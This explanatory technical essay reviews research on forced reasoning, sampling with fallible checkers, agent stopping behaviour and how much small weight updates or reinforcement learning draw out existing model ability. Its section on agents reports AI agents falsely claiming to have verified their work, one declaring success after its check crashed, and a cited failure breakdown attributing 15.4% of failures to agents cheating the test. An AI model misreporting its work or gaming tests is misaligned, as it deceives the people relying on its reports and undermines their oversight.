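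Aghajohari and colleagues forced models to continue reasoning up to 20 times within a budget of 32,000 tokens. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell steadily as its average reasoning grew from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens. They also compared normal and forced reasoning at three model sizes.

| DeepSeek model | AIME 2024, normal | AIME 2024, forced | GPQA Diamond, normal | GPQA Diamond, forced |
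|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 29.3% | 24.6% | 33.9% | 33.4% |
| 7 billion | 54.4% | 50.1% | 50.7% | 47.8% |
| 14 billion | 68.9% | 70.2% | 55.6% | 56.8% |

The largest of these models gained slightly, as did the 32-billion-parameter model in *s1*, so larger models may be better at rechecking their work. The models also differed in how much they reasoned without forcing. Even with forcing, the *s1* model averaged about 7,300 tokens on the AIME, less than half what the smallest DeepSeek model wrote without it.

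### When extra reasoning repairs an answer and when it breaks one

Aghajohari and colleagues traced one failure in which the smallest model first solved a geometry problem correctly in 9,287 tokens, well within its budget. The first two times it was forced to continue, it checked its work and gave the same answer, 113. The third time, it reconsidered parts it had already settled, got conflicting values and finished with the wrong answer, 15.

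A forced continuation can therefore do two things. Let a be the share of answers that are right when the model first tries to stop, r the chance that continuing repairs a wrong answer, and b the chance that it breaks a right one. Then

new accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)r

Suppose forcing a model to continue makes it repair 20 percent of its wrong answers (r) and break 5 percent of its right ones (b). A model at 50 percent accuracy rises to 57.5 percent, while a model at 90 percent falls to 87.5. If the rates stayed constant, repeated rounds would move both models towards r / (r + b), or 80 percent. In practice the rates probably change, because the wrong answers that are easy to repair are fixed first, while every later round can still break right ones. That would produce the rise and fall in accuracy that Ghosal and colleagues observed.

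The repair rate depends on why the model stopped. It is high if the model skipped a step it can perform, such as recounting the letters in a word, and low if the model had already finished or lacks an idea the problem requires. When Zavidnyi and colleagues forced their cap-trained model to continue, it used more tokens on the AIME without solving more problems.

Ghosal and colleagues offer a different explanation, that longer reasoning mainly makes the answers more varied. They picture the answers and the reward as two bell curves whose centers are a distance d apart. If s is the sum of the two variances, the average reward is proportional to

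(1 / √s) · exp( −d² / 2s )

This is greatest when s = d². More spread helps at first if the answers center on the wrong place, because some of them land near the right one, but any extra spread hurts if they center on the right answer. The researchers found that on GSM8K, the entropy of the smallest model's answers, a measure of how spread out they are, rose twelvefold as its reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens.

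They conclude that the early gains are largely an illusion. That conclusion is too strong, because a user who gets 87 right answers out of 100 instead of 82 is better off, whatever caused the improvement. The bell curves are also only an analogy, because a mathematics answer that is close to the right number gets no credit.

Muennighoff and colleagues found that longer answers were more often wrong. When they sampled answers repeatedly until one fit under a length limit, looser limits gave lower accuracy. But answers tend to be short when the model starts on the right track and long when it has to backtrack, so the mistakes may cause the length. The forcing experiments are better evidence that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, because they continue the same answer.

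How the wrapper extends the reasoning also matters. Aghajohari and colleagues took a model trained with a 24,000-token limit that had stopped improving near that length. Running it in Delethink's 8,000-token chunks, without changing its weights, raised its score on the 2025 AIME by nearly 4 points, almost as much as all its reinforcement learning had. Chunks of 16,000 tokens helped less, which fits their suspicion that the model stops less often when its window looks emptier. If so, a different wrapper can overcome a trained habit of stopping even when adding "Wait" doesn't.

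### Separate attempts

A wrapper can also use its tokens for several independent attempts and keep the most common answer. With about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K problem, Ghosal and colleagues' smallest model gained 10.1 points when the tokens were split among separate attempts followed by a vote, but lost 11.8 points when they all went to one long, forced attempt. Separate attempts can't overwrite each other, so a wrong one affects only a single vote.

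Voting fails when the right answer is rare. If a model finds it in 2 percent of attempts, a wrong answer will usually get more votes, so the wrapper needs a checker that can recognize a right answer. With a perfect checker, the wrapper's success rate is the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts, called pass@k, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k as before. At p = 0.02 and k = 100, this is 87 percent, so repeated attempts can make a rare ability dependable. If p is 0, the success rate stays at 0 however many attempts the wrapper makes.

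It is hard to tell from failures alone whether a model rarely succeeds at a task or never will. If it fails a hundred times in a row, its chance of success on each attempt, p, is probably below about 3 percent, but it could still be one in 10,000 or zero.

The formula also applies to one problem at a time, so using it with an average success rate can mislead. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds in 27 percent of attempts on a set of 128 mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96 percent of them. Ten attempts actually solve 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems and solves many others easily.

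A model that almost never solves a problem can still solve it given enough attempts. With up to 10,000 attempts per problem, at least one answer was right on 98 percent of the problems, but a majority vote over the same answers stayed near 43 percent. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had already noted that many of the problems that become solvable with more attempts have right answers that appear 1 percent of the time or less, so the checker has to pick out a rare right answer from many wrong ones.

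Some of those rare successes are luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would be right about once in 1,000 attempts. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking, which checks only the final answer, with marking by people who also read the solution. The automatic scores were too high at every number of attempts, and the share of right answers with faulty solutions was larger on harder tests. A pass@k of 98 percent therefore overstates how many problems the model can solve by sound reasoning.

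### What a fallible checker does to the result

Most checkers make mistakes. A set of tests may miss a bug, and a second model may approve a plausible error. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer and also 5 percent of wrong ones. If the model is right 2 percent of the time, then among 1,000 answers

- right and accepted: 20
- wrong and accepted: 5 percent of 980 = 49

Only 20 of the 69 accepted answers, or 29 percent, are right. Iyengar gives the general formula for a wrapper that picks at random among the accepted answers:

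success = (a / s) · [ 1 − (1 − s)^k ]

Here a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted, right or wrong. The bracket approaches 1 as k grows, but a / s doesn't change, so more attempts cannot raise the result above 29 percent. The table applies the formula to a rare ability (p = 0.02) and a missing one (p = 0).

| Attempts | Rare: at least one right | Rare: wrapper returns a right answer | Rare: wrapper returns a wrong answer | Missing: wrapper returns a wrong answer |
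|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 15% | 36% | 40% |
| 100 | 87% | 29% | 71% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 29% | 71% | 100% |

The checker's mistakes lower the success rate by only 3 points with ten attempts, but by 58 points with 100. When the model lacks the needed ability, more attempts turn a reported failure into a wrong answer that the checker has approved. A user can't easily tell this answer from a correct one, since the wrapper returns both as approved.

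A better checker restores the difference. If it accepted only 0.1 percent of wrong answers, 95 percent of accepted answers from the rare ability would be right. As a rule of thumb, the checker has to accept wrong answers less often than the model produces right ones, or most accepted answers will be wrong.

When a model needs many attempts before an answer passes a checker, that answer is more likely to be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) calculates this risk from the share of answers that pass. If the checker accepts 1 percent of wrong answers, about 9 percent of passing answers are wrong when one answer in 10 passes, and about half are wrong when one in 50 passes. When one in 100 passes, the checker's error rate explains every pass. Human experts who re-marked passing answers for the study also found more errors where the first pass had taken more attempts.

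Asking several checkers helps less than one might hope because they make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that, of eight language models acting as judges, at least six accepted a third of all wrong answers on a mathematics test. Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of one made almost no difference on that test but added as much as 4.8 points on GPQA. Using a second model to generate answers has a similar weakness. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on individual mathematics problems correlated at 0.80, so the two models mostly failed on the same problems.

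A checker can lower the success rate when there is only one attempt to check. A programming agent with 32 billion parameters fixed 32.5 percent of the bugs in a test set on a single try. When the wrapper discarded fixes that the checker rated below 0.5, the rate fell to 25.1 percent, because some of the discarded fixes were right and the wrapper had no other attempts to replace them.

### Agents that declare a task finished

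An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools such as a command line, and usually decides for itself when the task is done. This is the stopping decision on a larger scale, since an agent that wrongly declares the task done can cut short hours of work.

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) asked agents to write whole software projects from a description. It counts a run as an early termination if the agent declares an incomplete project finished within 100 turns, a somewhat arbitrary cutoff. Qwen3-Thinking did this on 49 percent of the tasks. GPT-5 more often failed by stopping to wait for a person to reply. A wrapper that answered "continue" might restart such a run.

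Agents also claim to have checked work that they haven't checked properly. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reviewed all 45 tasks that Moonshot's Kimi K3 failed on a command-line benchmark with one wrapper. The agent wrote a final report for 35 of them, and in each report it said it had verified every requirement. *CLI-Universe* (2026) describes an agent that had to translate a program from COBOL, an old business language, to Python. All five versions it wrote stored a book's owner in the place meant for the book's ID number. Its checking script crashed before comparing anything. The agent noted the error, didn't run the check again, and declared success.

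But early stopping is a minor cause of failure on very long tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of model and wrapper on 20 software projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, and sorted 526 failures by main cause. No combination completed more than 30 percent.

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The submitted code didn't work | 41.6% |
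| The agent ran out of time | 31.4% |
| The agent tried to cheat the test | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped too early | 7.6% |
| The agent checked its work poorly | 4.0% |

Poor checking also contributed to nearly all the other failures. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to classify them, and 524 of the 526 showed signs that better testing could have exposed the defect before the agent submitted its work. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model did the classifying and almost any undetected bug would show such a sign. It still suggests that these agents needed better checks more than extra time.

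Other results from the same study support the same conclusion. Among attempts at the same task, the one-fifth that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3 percent of the time, compared with 8.3 percent for the one-fifth that used the most. With one wrapper, 32 percent of the agents' tool calls exactly repeated an earlier call.

The simplest remedy for early stopping is a restart loop. The wrapper gives the agent the same task again, along with the files it left behind, and repeats this a set number of times. The same formula applies as with adding "Wait", since a restart can complete unfinished work or damage finished work. Damage is a real risk because agents also often keep working after they should stop. *Termination Lag* (2026) examined successful runs by five models on three programming benchmarks. In the main settings, a median of 35 to 60 percent of the steps came after the agent had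 produced a correct fix, and some of the later edits broke it.

A loop that stops as soon as an outside test passes avoids that damage, though its results can be no better than the test. Iyengar simulated this on programming-contest problems. Stopping at the first program that passed the public tests solved about as many problems as a fixed number of attempts, at 5 to 25 percent lower cost. Spending the savings on unsolved problems added only about half a point, since the models never solved most of them.

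### Teams of models

A wrapper can also give the same model several roles. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (Steele and Katz, 2026) tested whether models could work out a hidden string from documents about fictional people, for example by joining a relative's name to a birth year given elsewhere. A single model reasoned step by step and guessed. In a team, one copy of the model extracted the facts, another suggested ways to combine them, and a third wrote the guesses. If the guesses failed, the team received that feedback and tried again, for up to three rounds.

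| Model | Alone | As a team | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 33.3% | 80.0% | +46.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 40.0% | 53.3% | +13.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 0.0% | 26.7% | +26.7 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 6.7% | 20.0% | +13.3 |

Steele and Katz conclude that a team amplifies an ability the model already has and doesn't help weaker models. Their results don't support this well. DeepSeek-V2, which never succeeded alone, gained twice as much as Mixtral, which did best alone. Each score comes from only 15 trials, so Mixtral's gain amounts to two extra successes. Steele and Katz report p-values below 0.001 for LLaMA-3 and of 0.014 for Mixtral, but the test they name gives about 0.03 and 0.7 for these counts. Only LLaMA-3's gain is large enough to distinguish from chance.

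It is also unclear how much of the gain came from teamwork. When Steele and Katz removed the repeated rounds, the Mixtral team fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent, below the single model. The feedback included whether a guess was right, information the model could not have had by itself, so the wrapper was partly an augmenting one.

The team seemed to help LLaMA-3 with longer chains of facts. Alone, the model solved 80 percent of problems with two steps and none with four, while the team solved at least 60 percent at every length. This is consistent with the model being able to do each step but failing to complete them all in one attempt, though each figure comes from only about five trials. On easier tasks that only required finding facts stated together, teams did no better and often much worse, with Mixtral's score falling from 86.7 to 20 percent.

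### Trading parameters for tokens

A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, so a smaller model can make more attempts with the same computation. The example model with 4 billion parameters can make ten attempts with the computation that a model with 40 billion uses for one attempt of the same length. If the smaller model solves a problem 10 percent of the time, ten attempts and a perfect checker raise its success rate to 65 percent, which may well beat the larger model. The success rate rises only to about 10 percent if the smaller model solves the problem 1 percent of the time.

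Hopes for this exchange were high in 2024, when researchers found that pass@k kept rising over thousands of attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed where it breaks down. They used the ordinary tests of a programming benchmark as the checker and a much fuller set of tests to decide which programs were really right. A weaker model cannot catch up, however many attempts it makes, if

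P(strong model is right) > P(weak model is right, given that its program passes)

Several models did not meet this threshold when compared with a single attempt by GPT-4o. The researchers also counted the harm of releasing a faulty program. With realistic estimates of that harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten even if computation was free, and for some weak models it was zero.

A program that passes the tests is more likely to be right if a stronger model wrote it, because stronger models write far fewer wrong programs. The wrong programs they do write, however, are harder to detect. In Iyengar's later measurements, 31 percent of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the tests, compared with 1.5 percent for the much weaker Vicuna-7B.

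Iyengar also compared two Llama-3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. One attempt by the larger model uses as much of the budget as about eight attempts by the smaller one on mathematics, and about eleven on programming contests. With a budget equal to four attempts by the smaller model, the larger one couldn't answer at all, while three attempts by the smaller one, with a simulated checker, solved 36 percent of the mathematics problems. With large budgets, spending everything on the larger model was close to optimal.

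On programming contests, always using the strongest model came within about a point of the best choice on average. It was the best choice when the price per token was the same for both models or rose only with the square root of their size. A developer who pays for tokens may therefore prefer the larger model in cases where a developer who pays for computation would prefer the smaller one.

These Llama models date from 2024, and newer small models reason far better, which makes trading extra tokens for parameters more favorable on mathematics. In Kurtulush's tests, Qwen-2.5-7B with written reasoning easily beat the 32-billion-parameter version answering directly on GSM8K, though it may have used up to 14 times the computation. On MMLU, it scored lower than the larger model despite the same extra computation. The larger model also improved when it was allowed to reason, so extra tokens made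 up for the smaller model's missing parameters only when the larger model answered directly.

Choosing the best of several answers works less well for science questions than for mathematics because correct answers are harder to identify. Iyengar scored answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a system that combines many checkers. Choosing the highest-scoring answer gave 86 to 93 percent accuracy on a mathematics test but only about 43 percent on GPQA, a science test, less than a single judge achieved.

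Thinking longer or trying again gains almost nothing when the model is missing a fact. A model that hasn't learned when a university was founded could output a different year between 1500 and 2025 in each of 526 attempts, and one of them would be right, but only a checker that already had the date could identify it.

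## How small a change to the weights releases unused ability

When more retries no longer help, a developer can still change the model's weights. The smaller the change a task needs, the shallower the limit probably was.

### Training 13 numbers

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. Even at its smallest setting, it trains about 3 million numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method they call TinyLoRA. It replaces each matrix W with

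W′ = W + U S (v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ

Here V holds the input directions to which W responds most strongly, U holds the matching output directions, and S holds the strength of each response. All three come from W, and the researchers kept only the top two directions. Each P is a small, fixed random matrix. Training sets only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which determine how much of each P to add. Different weight matrices can share these numbers, so the whole model can have as few as one trained number.

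The researchers trained these numbers with GRPO. The model made eight attempts at each of 8,523 hard mathematics problems, and each attempt earned a reward only if its final answer was correct. The model went through the problems three times. For each update size, the researchers tried seven learning rates and kept the best. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, with the count of trained numbers in brackets.

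| Model | Before training | Smallest update | Medium update | Larger update | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (16) | 45.0 (252) | 46.1 (504) | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (13) | 53.2 (196) | 54.4 (392) | 55.2 |

Thirteen 16-bit numbers, 26 bytes in total, raised the larger model's score by 9.8 points, about two thirds of the 14.9 points it gained from full training.

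The first and last columns come from an earlier study by other researchers, so differences in prompts or marking could affect the comparison. This is a real concern on GSM8K, where Morris and colleagues give the 7-billion-parameter model's starting score as 76 percent in one experiment and 88.2 percent in the benchmark table. The model scores 91 to 92 percent with 13 trained numbers in both places, so the gain is either 15 points or less than 4. They don't explain why the starting scores differ. If the prompt behind the lower score led the model to answer in the wrong format, much of the 15-point gain may come from learning the right one. The harder tests are better evidence. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the score rose from 64.6 to 74.6 percent.

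### What 26 bytes can carry

Twenty-six bytes is 208 bits, enough to store about four of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies. The random matrices contain no mathematical knowledge, and everything else in the formula comes from the original weights. The rewards supplied at most one bit for each of about 205,000 attempts, but the trained model could store at most 208 bits of that information. Nearly all the skill behind the higher scores must therefore have been in the weights before training.

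Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. In their runs, larger updates tended to produce longer answers and higher rewards. A tendency to write out more steps may take very few bits to specify, but it can change the result of a calculation.

Supervised fine-tuning did much worse than reinforcement learning with updates of the same size. On GSM8K, starting from 76 percent, it reached 83 percent with 13 trained numbers and 84 percent with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 91 and 95 percent. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match. The researchers attribute this to the many details in a written solution that don't matter, such as its choice of words, which supervised training can't separate from the useful ones. Rewards consistently reinforce only the features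 that go with success, and the rest average out over repeated attempts.

If a tiny weight update removes a limit on what a model can do, that shows the limit was shallow. But when one method needs a large update, the limit may still be shallow, because another method might need a much smaller one.

The test problems may also resemble text from Qwen's pretraining. Morris and colleagues raise this possibility because Qwen models improve much more from tiny updates than Llama models do. Qwen generally needed about a tenth as many trained numbers to reach the same performance, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five. If Qwen was pretrained on similar problems, the 26 bytes may have released memorized solutions as well as general skill. Both would already have been in the weights, so the argument from storage still holds, but the result would be weaker evidence about new kinds of problems.

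Larger models consistently needed smaller updates to get close to their best scores. The 3-billion-parameter model gained only 29 percent of the full improvement from 16 trained numbers, so a developer of a budget model should expect to need more than 13 trained numbers. The experiments covered only mathematics.

### How much of the gain is presentation

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, scored each answer twice to separate better reasoning from better presentation. The strict score counted a correct answer only if it was inside particular tags, while the lenient score counted it in any form. A short run of reinforcement learning raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's strict score from 5.0 to 17.5 percent, but its lenient score only from 27.5 to 30.8 percent. Most of the apparent progress came from the model using the tags more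 often, in 53 percent of its answers after training compared with 9 percent before.

The researchers then looked for the internal patterns that training had strengthened, most of which corresponded to line breaks, arithmetic signs and the boundaries between steps. Adding these patterns to the untrained model's internal activity raised its strict score to 19.2 percent, about the same as the trained model's. This required no change to the weights, so the limit that short training removed was very shallow.

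Another 2,000 training steps at a constant learning rate raised the lenient score to 40.8 percent, compared with 30.0 percent for the starting model in that experiment. The score had plateaued earlier because the schedule gradually reduced the learning rate, not because the model had reached its limit. A researcher who stops early may therefore conclude that reinforcement learning teaches only format.

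Adding worked examples to the prompt raised a base model's score on GSM8K from 39.6 to 74.8 percent, almost the 76.0 percent that reinforcement learning achieved by changing the weights. On the harder problems in MATH-500, the examples raised the score only from 36.0 to 45.2 percent, while reinforcement learning reached 61.4 percent.

### Counting learned information in bits

The number of trained parameters is easy to vary, but it is a crude measure of the size of a change to the weights, since a parameter can store much less information than its 16 bits allow. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95 percent of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The share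 of the gap recovered followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters grew, across several tasks, model sizes and model families. Because the parameters were chosen at random, the result didn't depend on finding particular ones that control the ability.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a more direct measure. Imagine that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them one at a time, using the model's predictions to compress each one, so an answer that the model expects takes few bits to send. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way. The excess description length is

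EDL = Σᵢ [ bits for answer i before training on it − average bits for a new answer after all training ]

The second term is the loss that the finished model still has. Subtracting it leaves the information that training moved from the examples into the weights and that also helps on new questions.

For example, suppose two models train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, at 1 bit per answer, and finish at 0.1 bits. One drops to 0.1 bits after 10 questions, so its EDL is 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. The other improves evenly over all 1,000, so its excess averages 0.45 bits per answer and its EDL is 450 bits. The two models' scores match both before and after training, but the first model probably had the skill already and the second had to learn it. If the answers were random, neither model could improve on new questions, and the EDL would be close to zero.

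*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) applied the measure to tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to produce a large part of a model's best performance. Teaching a model something it didn't know took orders of magnitude more information for comparable performance. Controlled experiments linked this difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

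The measure depends on the training method as well as the model. A learning rate that is too low would spread the improvement over more examples and make an existing skill look newly taught. Donoway and colleagues also warn that learning the answer format causes an early drop in the bits needed, which an evaluator must separate from any gain in ability.

### Small sets of examples and single words

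A small set of examples can contain a lot of information. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 817 worked mathematics problems. It scored 57.1 percent on the AIME and 94.8 percent on MATH, while earlier models fine-tuned on about 100 times as many examples had scored 6.5 and 59.2 percent. Ye and colleagues conclude that the number of examples a model needs depends more on how much relevant knowledge it gained in pretraining than on how hard the task is. They add that the model needs room to write long reasoning.

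The result fits the view that the ability was already present, but it is weaker evidence than TinyLoRA's. If each solution ran to 5,000 tokens, the 817 examples would contain about 4 million tokens of detailed reasoning, so the model could have learned some new methods from them. Selecting the examples also added outside information, because Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and used strong reasoning models to find the ones those models often failed.

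The change can also be small when measured in words. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning, which began its answers with "Alright" and wrote about twice as much. They changed some of the base model's words as it wrote, without changing its weights.

| How the answer was written | Score on 120 AIME problems |
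|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two models disagreed | 14.7% |
| Same opening, with the trained model's top choice wherever they disagreed | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

Giving the base model one opening word recovered about a third of the gain from training. Using the trained model's choice at about 4 percent of positions recovered 90 percent of the gain. The base model still wrote everything else, so it could carry out most of the reasoning when steered at the right points.

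Four percent of a 6,200-token answer is still about 250 choices, and the method has to run the trained model at every position to find them. Fixed rules for adding words such as "Wait" didn't give the same benefit. A wrapper could easily supply the opening word, but the later choices needed training because they depend on the text so far.

If later training mostly brings out existing skills, a base model's score should be a poor guide to its potential. In a survey of thousands of models, Zhang and colleagues found that base models with more pretraining computation often scored lower than those with less, but the best scores after fine-tuning rose much more steadily with computation.

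### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a newsletter article, compares a base model to a Formula 1 car. A team gets most of its improvement during the season by refining the car it started with. The article gives the example of a small open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 without much change to its pretraining. It says later training can also teach new skills, but it is hard to know whether a skill is really new because something similar may have been in the pretraining data.

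*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images, giving the models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then solved more of the problems. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

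Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it rarely got right and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. On the harder AIME problems, they found valid reasoning in five of the six clear cases. A model can hardly pass a full set of programming tests by luck.

The two curves cross, which shows that training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. This can happen even when training greatly improves the average success rate. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5 percent of attempts, and training raises the success rate on one to 95 percent and lowers it on the other to zero. The score with one attempt rises from 5 to 47.5 percent, but the score with 100 attempts falls from 99 to 50 percent.

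An average over many problems can't show that training added nothing, because a model could gain a few new solutions while losing a larger number of old ones. The average also counts a problem solved once in 128 attempts the same as one solved reliably. The training in these experiments rewarded only complete success, so the models could learn only from problems they already sometimes solved.

Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that the trained model got right but the base model got wrong when it always chose its most probable next token. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model.

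| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 problems solved by the base model | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

Training therefore did not make any of these 29 problems solvable for the first time. The base model already succeeded on them in almost a quarter of its attempts, so the result is weak evidence about problems that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts, or never.

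The loss of range is also partly avoidable. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested a mixture that used the trained model's choices only where it disagreed with the base model. The mixture solved 67.5 percent of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model. Most of the benefit of training therefore doesn't require giving up the base model's variety, although this method has to run both models.

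### Training on problems the model had never solved

To test whether reinforcement learning can add an ability, researchers need a task on which the starting model fails almost completely. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built one from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about designing factories that sort robots by colored tape. They turned the game into a programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining and wrote new families of puzzles. In one family, the program has to recognize tapes that contain a given series of colors.

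A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles in this family and solved none, so its average success rate was probably below 0.03 percent. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because no attempt earned a reward.

The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of tests that each program passed. Training on partial credit alone stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. But it had improved the model enough that they could switch back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, the model still solved less than 1 percent of the puzzles. Its success rate then jumped, and it eventually solved all of them.

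This is strong evidence that training can produce a skill that repeated sampling would not have found in practice. The model had no solutions to copy, though the tests did supply outside information by showing which incomplete programs were closer to working. The experiment can't show how much of the skill was new, because the model could already program and may have needed only to combine familiar methods in an unfamiliar language. Training the model with TinyLoRA on the same puzzles would help test this, since success from changing only a few dozen numbers would suggest that the model already had most of the method.

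An earlier study, ProRL, reached a similar conclusion by training for much longer than usual. According to Sun and colleagues, it improved results on letter-grid puzzles, where the base model did poorly. They add that such evidence often comes from large and varied training sets, which makes it hard to tell what caused the improvement.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that short and long training can have opposite effects. Let z be the score that a model gives a token before converting it to a probability. In a simplified model of training, the average change in the score of token v is

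change in z(v) = η · π(v) · [ (1 − π(v)) A(v) − Σ π(u) A(u) ]

where π is a token's current probability, A is its advantage, η is the learning rate and the sum covers all the other tokens. Because π(v) multiplies everything else, a rare token barely moves however good it is. Suppose a common, fairly good choice has a probability of 0.6 and an advantage of 0.5, while a rare, better one has a probability of 0.001 and an advantage of 2. If the advantages average out to zero across all choices, training pushes the common choice up 150 times as hard.

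At first, the model concentrates on what already works, and its range narrows. Once the common choice is almost certain, the model has little left to gain from it. If the model then samples the better choice, the rewards favor that choice over the old one, and the range can widen again. This would explain why Yue and colleagues saw narrowing while ProRL found new solutions. However, the analysis covers a single choice of token, and a rare choice may become so improbable in the first phase that the model never samples it again.

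### Adding a few solutions from a stronger model

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a small number of worked solutions to start training on the hardest problems. They first sampled up to 256 answers to each problem to find problems at the edge of a model's ability. They then fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 solutions to such problems, written by a teacher model, before using ordinary reinforcement learning on a wider set of problems. They repeated the process three times.

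Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. The five starting models had failed on 538 test problems in total, and 226 of these became solvable. Another 38 problems that had been solvable no longer were, so total failures fell to 350.

Some of the 226 gains may not reflect new ability. The researchers calculate that 256 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.2 percent. If the true rate were 0.2 percent, a second set of 256 attempts would have a 40 percent chance of solving the problem without training. Sampling the starting models again would show how many of the gains came from chance. But chance alone can't easily explain the rise in the average, because it could equally have raised the average under ordinary reinforcement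 learning, where no rise occurred.

The starting scores also look too low. A DeepSeek reasoning model with 8 billion parameters scored zero on the 2024 AIME with one attempt, while a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29.3 percent in tests by Aghajohari and colleagues. If a short output limit cut off the larger model's reasoning, the training may partly have taught it to finish within that limit.

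The worked solutions make it harder to tell what reinforcement learning contributed. They may have introduced methods that the models lacked, which reinforcement learning then made reliable. Yue and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning could widen the range of problems a model solves, even though reinforcement learning alone did not. The experiment therefore shows that worked solutions and reinforcement learning work together, but not that rewards alone would have been enough.

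### When training has to build the ability

How often the model already succeeds largely determines what kind of training it needs. GRPO learns from a group of attempts only if some succeed and others fail. Cai and colleagues give the chance of this, for G attempts that each succeed with probability p, as

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

With eight attempts per group, the chance that a group is useful is 88 percent at the success rate on Du and colleagues' 29 problems. It falls to 0.8 percent if the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and to about one in 125,000 if it succeeds once in a million. At the first rate, most groups help to remove the bad habit, but at the last, a developer could train for weeks without a single useful group.

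A smaller update doesn't reduce the number of attempts the model generates in training. TinyLoRA's training run generated the same 205,000 attempts whether it adjusted 13 numbers or 100,000. Tiny updates mainly save memory and let one server keep many specialized versions of a model.

When success is too rare, the developer has to make it more common by giving partial credit or supplying worked solutions. Partial credit works if a program can distinguish a nearly correct answer from a hopeless one, which is easier for code than for a mathematical argument. Worked solutions require a stronger model or a human expert. Either approach can still take many attempts. At 768 attempts per step, Sun and colleagues' model made about 346,000 attempts at one family of puzzles during the 450 steps before its sudden improvement. Rewards can't supply missing facts, so the model still has to learn those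 from training text.

A newly built skill may also be narrow. Sun and colleagues trained models to write simulations of bouncing balls and tested them on changed versions of the task. The models handled harder cases and combinations of skills they had learned separately, though less well as complexity increased. They mostly failed when a problem required a different kind of solution, such as finding a starting position that makes the ball repeat its path exactly. A developer who needs many unrelated skills may have to pay to train each one separately, and at some point a larger model could be cheaper.
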